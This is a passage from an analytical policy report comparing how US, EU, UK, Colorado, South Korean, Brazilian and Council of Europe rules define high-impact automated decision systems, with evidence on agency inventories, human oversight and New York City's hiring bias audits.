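The waiver has the strictest controls. The Chief AI Officer must assess the particular system, tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year. The memorandum requires neither a formal risk assessment nor a yearly renewal for a finding that a use is not high-impact, yet that finding exempts the use from all seven practices at once. Agencies therefore have good reason to prefer a finding to a waiver. Such a finding resembles the EU's Article 6(3) filter, because the organisation itself decides that its system contributes too little to fall under the stricter rules.

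The pilot exemption makes sense for small trials, because an agency often cannot tell how a tool performs until somebody uses it. But the memorandum does not limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last. During a pilot, agencies must apply the minimum practices only "where practicable". A person wrongly flagged in a pilot may suffer the same harm as one wrongly flagged by a fully deployed tool, which is presumably why Canada's rules cover pilots that affect real clients.

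### The 2025 inventory

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI across the US federal government. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had more of these than any other agency. These totals include planned, trial and retired uses but leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 US federal AI inventory, compared with about 16% for rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The number of such uses still rose, from roughly 340 to 445, because the inventory grew by nearly 70%. NASA lowered the 2025 share because it began to include research and went from 18 uses to 425, only one of which is high-impact. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%.

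A further 110 uses fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided that these uses were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition of high-impact "extremely narrow". Friedler suggested that the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. The inventory alone cannot show which explanation is right, since an agency with a truly minor tool would give the same reason as one that wanted to avoid the safeguards.

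### Homeland Security's exemptions

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration and border agencies, relied heavily on such findings. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* says that in January 2026 DHS reported 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses. In the rest of the government, the share was about 14%, calculated by subtracting DHS's figures from the national ones. This comparison is rough because the two counts come from different months and the national one includes inactive uses. DHS may also have more tools that only support decisions in policing and immigration.

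One of the exempted tools is ELITE, which Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS said that ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". This is a reasonable description of the tool's role, since an officer still decides whom to arrest. But officers go to the address, and if it is wrong, they may confront a family that has nothing to do with the case. Canada's rules would cover a tool that gave an officer information for an administrative decision, regardless of how important the information was, unless the tool counted as a national security system.

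DHS did label Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Immigration and border agents began using this phone app in May 2025 to compare people's faces or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop reported that eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plans, and had neither a suitable fail-safe nor a way for people to appeal. ICE had not yet missed the deadline, because the memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document their safeguards, but in the meantime the label gave little protection to people the app misidentified.

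The technology may also spread beyond the agencies that the memorandum binds. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported on a DHS document that outlined plans to give local police face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. The memorandum covers AI used on a federal agency's behalf, but probably not a local force's use of the app for its own investigations.

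### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make every high-impact use comply with the minimum practices or safely stop it. Around that date, several agencies edited their inventories. Some added details about their safeguards, while others removed the high-impact label.

DHS published its update only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had generally filled in the missing information about safeguards, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The memorandum required DHS to switch off any of those tools that did not comply, but the article did not establish whether the department had switched any off between April and July.

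The update also changed the status of several tools.

| Tool | Change | Explanation in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| ICE's licence-plate capture and analysis | From operational to pilot | None, and ICE deleted the safeguard entries |
| Border agency's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to not high-impact | None, and the agency deleted the safeguard entries |
| Visa database search with face recognition | High-impact to not high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for any decision |
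| Airport security agency's "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | None, but the agency described its safeguards |
| ICE's "Hurricane Score" for predicting who will abscond | Retired | Not reported |
| ICE's AI-assisted résumé screening | Retired | Not reported |

The licence-plate tool is the most doubtful case. DHS said it had been operational since September 2025, and all its safeguards were still "in-progress" in January. Calling it a pilot after the deadline exempted ICE from completing them, provided the tool met the conditions for a pilot. ICE may have cut back its use enough to meet those conditions, but nothing in the public inventory suggests it did. Drivers whose plates a camera records can hardly opt out, either.

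The two retirements are more encouraging, although ICE's motives are unclear. ICE had used the Hurricane Score since 2019 to rate people in immigration proceedings from one to five, with higher scores for a higher predicted risk of disappearing. It may have dropped the tool because of the memorandum's deadline or because it found that the tool did not work. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped in the way ICE intended.

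Pressure to narrow the high-impact category has continued. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That advice appears to conflict with the memorandum's list of high-impact uses, which includes screening applicants, and ICE had labelled its résumé tool high-impact in January. The Government of Canada, by contrast, expressly includes tools that filter candidates for interview.

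Outside reviewers have been more critical. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact AI uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

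### A points score or a presumption?

A clear advantage of the American presumption is that harmless features cannot offset a serious one. A tool that assesses asylum seekers is presumed high-impact even if its data are tidy and its algorithm is simple. Outsiders can also criticise the American decisions more easily. Anyone can read DHS's sentence about ELITE and disagree with it, whereas somebody who doubts a Canadian score has to work through dozens of answers, though departments do publish the results.

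Safeguards are harder to avoid under Canada's scoring system. An American official can remove every safeguard with one finding about a vague phrase. A Canadian department with a system at 98 points and weak mitigation would have to change its risk answers enough to lower the score by 14 points to reach Level II, and it would still need an expert review, a public notice and a published assessment. Classification mistakes therefore do less damage in Canada, because a system that drops a level keeps most of its safeguards. The main exception is the drop from Level III to Level II, which removes the requirement for a human decision.

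A government could combine the two methods by presuming that any system affecting liberty, asylum or subsistence belongs in at least Level III, and using the score only to decide whether it needs to go higher. This would stop good paperwork from offsetting a severe potential harm and avoid an all-or-nothing argument over "principal basis".

Under either method, departments would still have a conflict of interest because they grade themselves. Canada reduces this conflict by publishing expert reviews and requiring ministers to approve Level IV systems, but a department can avoid that approval by scoring its system too low. In the US, the reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency, and an agency doesn't need an assessment if it finds that its tool is not high-impact. In both countries, the lowest grades therefore get the least independent checking, even though departments have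 the most reason to want them.

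## How else have laws drawn the line?

Data protection law in the EU and the UK regulates significant decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement, whatever the field. Colorado's new law also regulates decisions, but only in certain areas, and it includes decisions that a computer merely influences. South Korea's AI law and a Brazilian bill list sensitive areas, much as the EU AI Act does. The duties in the Council of Europe's AI treaty grow with the severity and probability of harm, and the treaty has no list of areas.

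### Decisions without a person: GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whatever technique is used. It covers the automatic refusal of an online loan, and would cover a debt notice from a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's if no official had looked at it.

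An organisation may make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work on crime.

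The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because an official who signs off can take the whole decision outside the rule, provided that the official's involvement is real. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an official's sign-off doesn't affect whether a fraud score is high-risk. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22's condition of real involvement in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part, so the decisions counted as automated.

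### When a score is itself the decision

A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, the rules on automated decisions might not have required anyone to give her an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender could have said that an employee made it, and in any case the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

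The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in another case that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

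The SCHUFA ruling puts the duty on the party that knows how the score works, and it could matter well beyond credit. If European recruiters rejected nearly every applicant a hiring tool graded "low", the tool's supplier might be making automated decisions about those applicants, even though recruiters sent the rejections.

But the court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and the share of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 90% of them. Many also have low incomes and large debts, so the bank might have refused 70% without seeing a score. The 20-point gap is a better measure of the score's influence, but outsiders can rarely find out how many applicants the bank would have refused without the score. The ruling also concerned contracts, so it does not settle whether a fraud flag that leads to a home visit, but not to a cut in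 benefits, affects somebody significantly enough.

The rule may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

### Britain reverses the starting point

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect in February 2026. Previously, an organisation could not make a significant decision by computer alone unless an exception applied. Now it generally can, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

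An employer in Leeds can therefore use software alone to reject job applicants without their consent, as long as it offers those safeguards. An employer in Lyon would first have to show that one of the GDPR's exceptions applied.

The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute roughly what the Amsterdam court said. It also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, so a credit agency there can more easily argue that the lender makes the decision.

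The government justified the change by arguing that the old rule discouraged useful automation, including of decisions that nobody would want to contest. That is plausible for simple matters such as confirming someone's age. But protection now depends more on people complaining, and few may do so, judging by the appeal figures for private Medicare plans in the US.

Neither version of the rule would have had much effect on the Home Office tools described earlier. Officials made the visa decisions after the streaming tool had rated the applicants, and officials still decide asylum claims after reading the AI summaries.

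### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado first tried to prevent discrimination before it happened. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US and required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This covered unintended differences in outcome as well as deliberate ones. Companies had to respond as a careful company would to risks they knew of or could have foreseen, but they didn't have to achieve a perfect result.

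The act also set out how companies should show that care. Employers, for instance, would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but criticised its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments. Lawmakers failed to agree on any in their 2025 session or in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. They instead postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A working group Polis had set up then produced a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed both houses by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody can know whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination.

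| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme and impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reports to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
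| Human review of an adverse decision | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

### What the replacement gives people

Suppose a woman applies for a flat in Denver in March 2027, and the letting company uses software to rank applicants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the company must tell her it uses this software, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. If it turns her down, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. She can ask for the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

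If the tool confused her with a namesake who had been evicted, she can have the record corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision. That person must look at the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output". These requirements are more exact than the EU AI Act's rules on oversight, and the EU act includes no right to a second decision. However, Colorado lets a company refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable.

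Colorado's law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It includes private housing, whereas the EU's list would probably cover a private landlord's tool only if it assessed creditworthiness. The law omits policing, courts and immigration. It includes public benefits, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor better than a state agency.

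The law covers a tool if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This threshold is lower than the "principal basis" test in the US federal memorandum. Human involvement does not exempt a tool from the law, although it can under the GDPR.

Developers must give their customers instructions and describe the tool's training data, "known limitations" and known risks, including any bias they have found. They do not have to test for bias, so a developer that has never looked for it may have none to disclose. The impact assessments in the 2024 act would have made it harder to remain unaware of bias.

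### What the Colorado law leaves out

Several exemptions cover tools much like those that have caused trouble elsewhere. The law does not treat activities related to fraud prevention as consequential decisions, so a welfare fraud score like Rotterdam's would probably be exempt, although it is a standard example of a high-risk system in the EU.

Health care is on the list, but most of the duties do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These include health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. The hospital model that underestimated Black patients' needs and a tool like nH Predict would probably be exempt. Patients would get a general notice that the organisation uses advanced technologies. A hospital usually doesn't have to explain its software to patients, but it must explain decisions about financial assistance. It must also explain its software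 to rejected job applicants, because the exemption doesn't extend to hiring.

Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms, and medical devices under federal oversight are exempt. These exceptions avoid duplicating rules in other laws. But HIPAA mainly protects the privacy of health data and does not require a hospital to explain how a model ranked its patients.

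Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company 60 days to fix it before he takes action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The state legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the financial year to June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will apply for only half of that year, but it covers employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

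People who suffer discrimination can still sue under older laws, and the new statute helps them do so. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, and divides fault between them according to what each did. It also voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party. In California, the applicants suing Workday litigated for years to establish that a vendor could be liable.

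### Why Colorado changed course

Supporters of the change mainly argued that the 2024 act cost too much for what it achieved. Businesses called it overly complex and burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first "was pretty aggressive" and that he might have been a little ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

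Opponents say the legislature removed the parts of the law that could have prevented harm. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says the removed parts include the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that many of the organisations most likely to use these tools are exempt.

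The opponents have the better argument on hidden bias. A rejected applicant can spot a false eviction record, but one applicant can't tell that a tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Someone has to compare many cases to find that out, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so. Supporters can fairly reply that an impact assessment might have become a form that nobody read. Correction and review also give something concrete to someone who has just lost a flat.

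The federal government added to the pressure from business lobbying. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 act on constitutional grounds including free speech, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the federal government's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

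The Justice Department argued that the act itself caused discrimination. According to its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, every tool's results will differ somewhat by group, so companies that feared liability would adjust their tools until the differences disappeared, and would then be treating people according to race or sex. The department also objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

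Some companies might well have done that, but there are other ways to reduce a disparity. The developers of the American hospital model removed most of the gap between Black and white patients by having the model predict illness as well as cost, without giving it anyone's race.

### A lawsuit on hold

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it for some time. The parties to the xAI case agreed to pause it, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) put their agreement into effect on 27 April. The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement from the same legislative session. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. Its wording does not limit this protection to xAI.

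The company has not needed to make that request yet, and the docket listed none on 16 November. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June, but the order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules implementing the law. If the attorney general adopted the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January, xAI would have until 29 January to file, and the court would then need time to rule. Read literally, the order would bar him from ever penalising a company for ignoring the law during January.

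Both sides asked for the order, so it is not a judgment on either law. EPIC thinks the replacement law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, since it dropped many of the provisions xAI challenged. The equal protection claim looks the most likely to be moot. A free speech claim might survive in some form, because developers still have to make disclosures about their products.

### The fight over "materially influence"

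Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt rules by 1 January on explanations, correction and human review. He may also adopt rules that clarify "materially influence", which could change how many tools the law covers. He published a draft on 11 August and held a hearing on 26 October, according to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

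A revised draft from October presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the consistency test removed. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the test confuses correlation with causation and so "penalizes accuracy".

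The statistical point is correct. Suppose a recruiter rejects 80% of applicants, the software marks 80% for rejection, and she looks at its output but ignores it. Even if the two judgements are unrelated, the software will also have marked about 80% of the people she rejects, and the presumption would apply to all of those matching cases. If both are good at spotting weak candidates, the figure will be higher.

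The presumption makes sense, though, as a rule about who must produce evidence. The rejected applicant cannot show what the recruiter was thinking, whereas the employer can keep notes of her reasons. Without the presumption, an employer could defeat most claims by saying she would have reached the same view anyway.

The Chamber also objects to a requirement to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, and would prefer disclosure by category only. The woman in Denver needs the name, because she cannot get an eviction record corrected if she knows only that it came from "public records". The draft would also let people see their final score. They could correct the facts behind it but could not demand a change to the score itself, because the statute excludes scores and predictions from the right of correction.

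Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber calls this too vague to plan around and wants at least 12 months before the duties apply. EPIC, by contrast, complains that the draft would let deployers avoid responsibility. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 and have very different thresholds, which complicates matters for companies that operate in several states.

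### South Korea's list

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. AI is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and operates in one of the areas on a statutory list:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear safety
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- hiring, loan screening and similar evaluations of individuals
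- transport
- decisions by public bodies, such as eligibility for public services
- assessment of school pupils

A system must meet both conditions. A hospital's appointment software is in a listed area but would be unlikely to meet the first condition. The government can add areas by decree, whereas the European Commission can add uses only within the EU's existing eight areas.

The list covers little of policing and migration. It names biometric analysis but not reoffending scores, lie detection or asylum. A court or regulator might place some of these under evaluations of individuals or decisions by public bodies, but the wording is unclear.

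A business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. The EU has no equivalent confirmation for a provider that claims an exemption. If the AI is high-impact, the business must notify users, manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. It must also be able to explain the results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. The act only asks businesses to make an effort to carry out impact assessments, though public bodies must favour products that have been assessed.

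The act's largest gap is that it may not cover organisations that use AI on other people. It binds businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A company that buys a hiring tool to screen its own applicants looks more like the vendor's customer, so it may have no duties under the act, even though it controls what happens to the applicants. In the EU, that company would be a deployer with duties of its own.

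Penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI law, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. It would ban some uses of AI and list others as high-risk, including in recruitment, education, public services, health, justice, policing and migration. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the systems' effects on people's rights. People affected could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review. A public authority could add uses to the high-risk list using criteria in the law and, unlike in the EU, the new uses would not have to fall within areas already listed.

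The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The Chamber had not voted on it by the end of that year. If the deputies amend the text, it must return to the Senate before it goes to the president.

### A treaty without a list

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 1 requires each country's measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No area is automatically subject to strict rules or exempt from them. A tax authority's fraud model or a companion app for teenagers could therefore receive close scrutiny, although neither clearly fits the EU's list.

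Countries must make sure that somebody identifies, assesses and reduces these risks throughout a system's life, records the results and, where appropriate, tests the system before its first use. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights it violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention does not prescribe a method for grading risk. The Council of Europe published an optional one, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. A city that wanted to score welfare claimants for fraud would go through four steps:

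1. Study the context. The city would look at who the claimants are, how past investigators labelled the training data and what happens after a flag, and then decide whether the tool needs a fuller assessment.
2. Consult the people it may affect, such as claimants and welfare advisers.
3. Assess each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects), its reversibility and its probability.
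4. Plan what to do, trying first to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and only then to restore people's position or compensate them.

The city would repeat the work when the tool or its circumstances changed.

HUDERIA allows finer distinctions than the EU's criteria for reversibility. For example, an assessor can rate a week's delay in a benefit as much less serious than deportation. HUDERIA also covers what happens after a system flags a case, which a list based on a product's intended purpose can miss.

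With this flexibility, two cities could assess the same tool and reach different answers. HUDERIA sets no score at which particular duties begin, and a city that wants the tool can rate a harm as unlikely because nobody has looked for it. The same conflict of interest exists with Canada's questionnaire, but its score at least triggers fixed safeguards.

The treaty also gives countries some choice about whom it covers. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in some other suitable way. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan have signed the treaty, but signing does not bind them to carry it out. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council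 of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers scrutiny | Who must comply | Sensitive areas | Main requirements | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision without real human involvement | Public and private bodies | Any, with a separate directive for police | A valid exception, and usually human review and a chance to contest | Since 2018 |
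| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | The same | Public and private bodies | Any, with separate provisions for police | Notice, human review and a chance to contest | Since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | An intended purpose that matches a listed use, or a regulated product | Providers and deployers | Eight areas, plus products such as medical devices | Testing, documentation, oversight and notice | Duties for listed uses start in December 2027 |
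| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Developers and deployers doing business in the state | Education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health and public services, with large exemptions | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | From January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A significant potential effect in a listed area | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Health, hiring, loans, public services, police biometrics, schools and infrastructure | Notice, risk management, explanation and supervision | Since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
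| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | A listed high-risk use | Developers and deployers | Similar to the EU's, plus health | Impact assessment, explanation and human review | No, still a bill at the end of 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | The severity and probability of harm | Countries that ratify it | Any, except national security and defence | Risk management, remedies and safeguards in national law | Not by the end of 2025 |
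| Canada's directive | Any automated help with an official's decision, graded by points | Most federal departments | Any administrative decision, except in national security | Safeguards that rise over four levels | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agencies | 15 presumed categories, including policing, immigration, benefits and health | Seven minimum practices | Yes |

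## Do the required safeguards work?

The safeguard with the best record is measuring how a system affects people and acting on the results. Research on human review has produced mixed findings. Published audits and impact assessments have achieved little so far, partly because organisations can often decide that the duty doesn't apply to them. The EU's duties for listed uses have not taken effect yet, so the evidence comes from similar rules and voluntary efforts.

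Much of the evidence shows only that people avoided a safeguard. If an employer never commissions a bias audit, its case can't show whether audits detect bias. To learn that, researchers need cases where an employer commissioned a proper audit and still missed the problem. Stronger enforcement would lead more employers to commission audits, but that wouldn't help if the audits are poor.

### Human oversight

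Automation bias can lead an official to act on a wrong flag, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people take mental shortcuts and may assume that the software's judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Officials may also rely on software selectively, following it when it confirms what they already believe about a group and overruling it when it doesn't, so that their review adds prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in the Netherlands, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.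 This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, and automation bias appeared in neither experiment. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though if so, that alertness may fade.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The result suggests that people who are less inclined to trust a machine blindly are not necessarily better at recognising when it is right, though findings from cadets may not apply to benefits officials.

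Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the outcome and gained by finishing quickly. Studies in which experts did realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. But an official with a daily quota may also have little incentive to check carefully.

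Giving reviewers time to think seems to help in recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare candidate lists compiled by recruiters, by AI matching, and by a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer lists, although a fair list does not guarantee fair hiring.

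An agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the software. Suppose a fraud tool flags 1,000 claimants, 850 of whom are honest. A reviewer who dismisses 300 flags at random clears about 255 honest people and 45 fraudsters, and 85% of the remaining flags are still wrong. A careful reviewer who dismisses 300 flags, all of honest people, has the same override rate. The agency can tell these reviewers apart only by independently checking a sample of cases, including ones they dismissed.

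### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by race and sex
- post a summary of the results on its website
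- tell applicants that it uses the tool

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits do not have to cover disability or age, although age discrimination is the main claim against Workday. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Lawmakers relied on publicity, job seekers' choices and the threat of discrimination claims to push employers towards fairer tools.

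The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

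The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. They may have had no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or hidden the report too well for the students to find. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law, an effect that a count of audits would miss.

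Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Daily fines would total at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit showing bias could help applicants win much more in a discrimination case. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, the traditional threshold for possible bias. This may be because the tools were fair or because employers withheld the worst results.

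### Weak audits that followed the rules

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits the team could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. In this larger set, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low share of ratios below 0.8 that Wright's team found, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

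Some of the problems they found were breaches of the law, but many were not.

| Problem | How common | Did it break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| No date for the tool's first use | 86% of audits | Yes |
| No 2024 report found to follow one from 2023 | 12 of 25 reports | Possibly, unless the employer had stopped using the tool |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits | No, if the audit disclosed how many |
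| Test data used instead of real applicants | 16% of reports | No, if there was too little real data |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits | No |

Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the tool would have selected 45 of 150 Black applicants, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

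Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst-case assumption is unrealistic. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants came from the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the test data were useless. Certain auditors took applicants' scores from a random number generator, which cannot reveal anything about the tool.

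The required measure can also hide bias. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. If two groups of equal size differed only by the small scoring penalty in the earlier hiring example, an auditor who followed the rules would report an impact ratio of about 0.85, which looks acceptable. The ratio would be about 0.65 at a cut-off that only 5% of the favoured group reached.

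### Enforcement of Local Law 144

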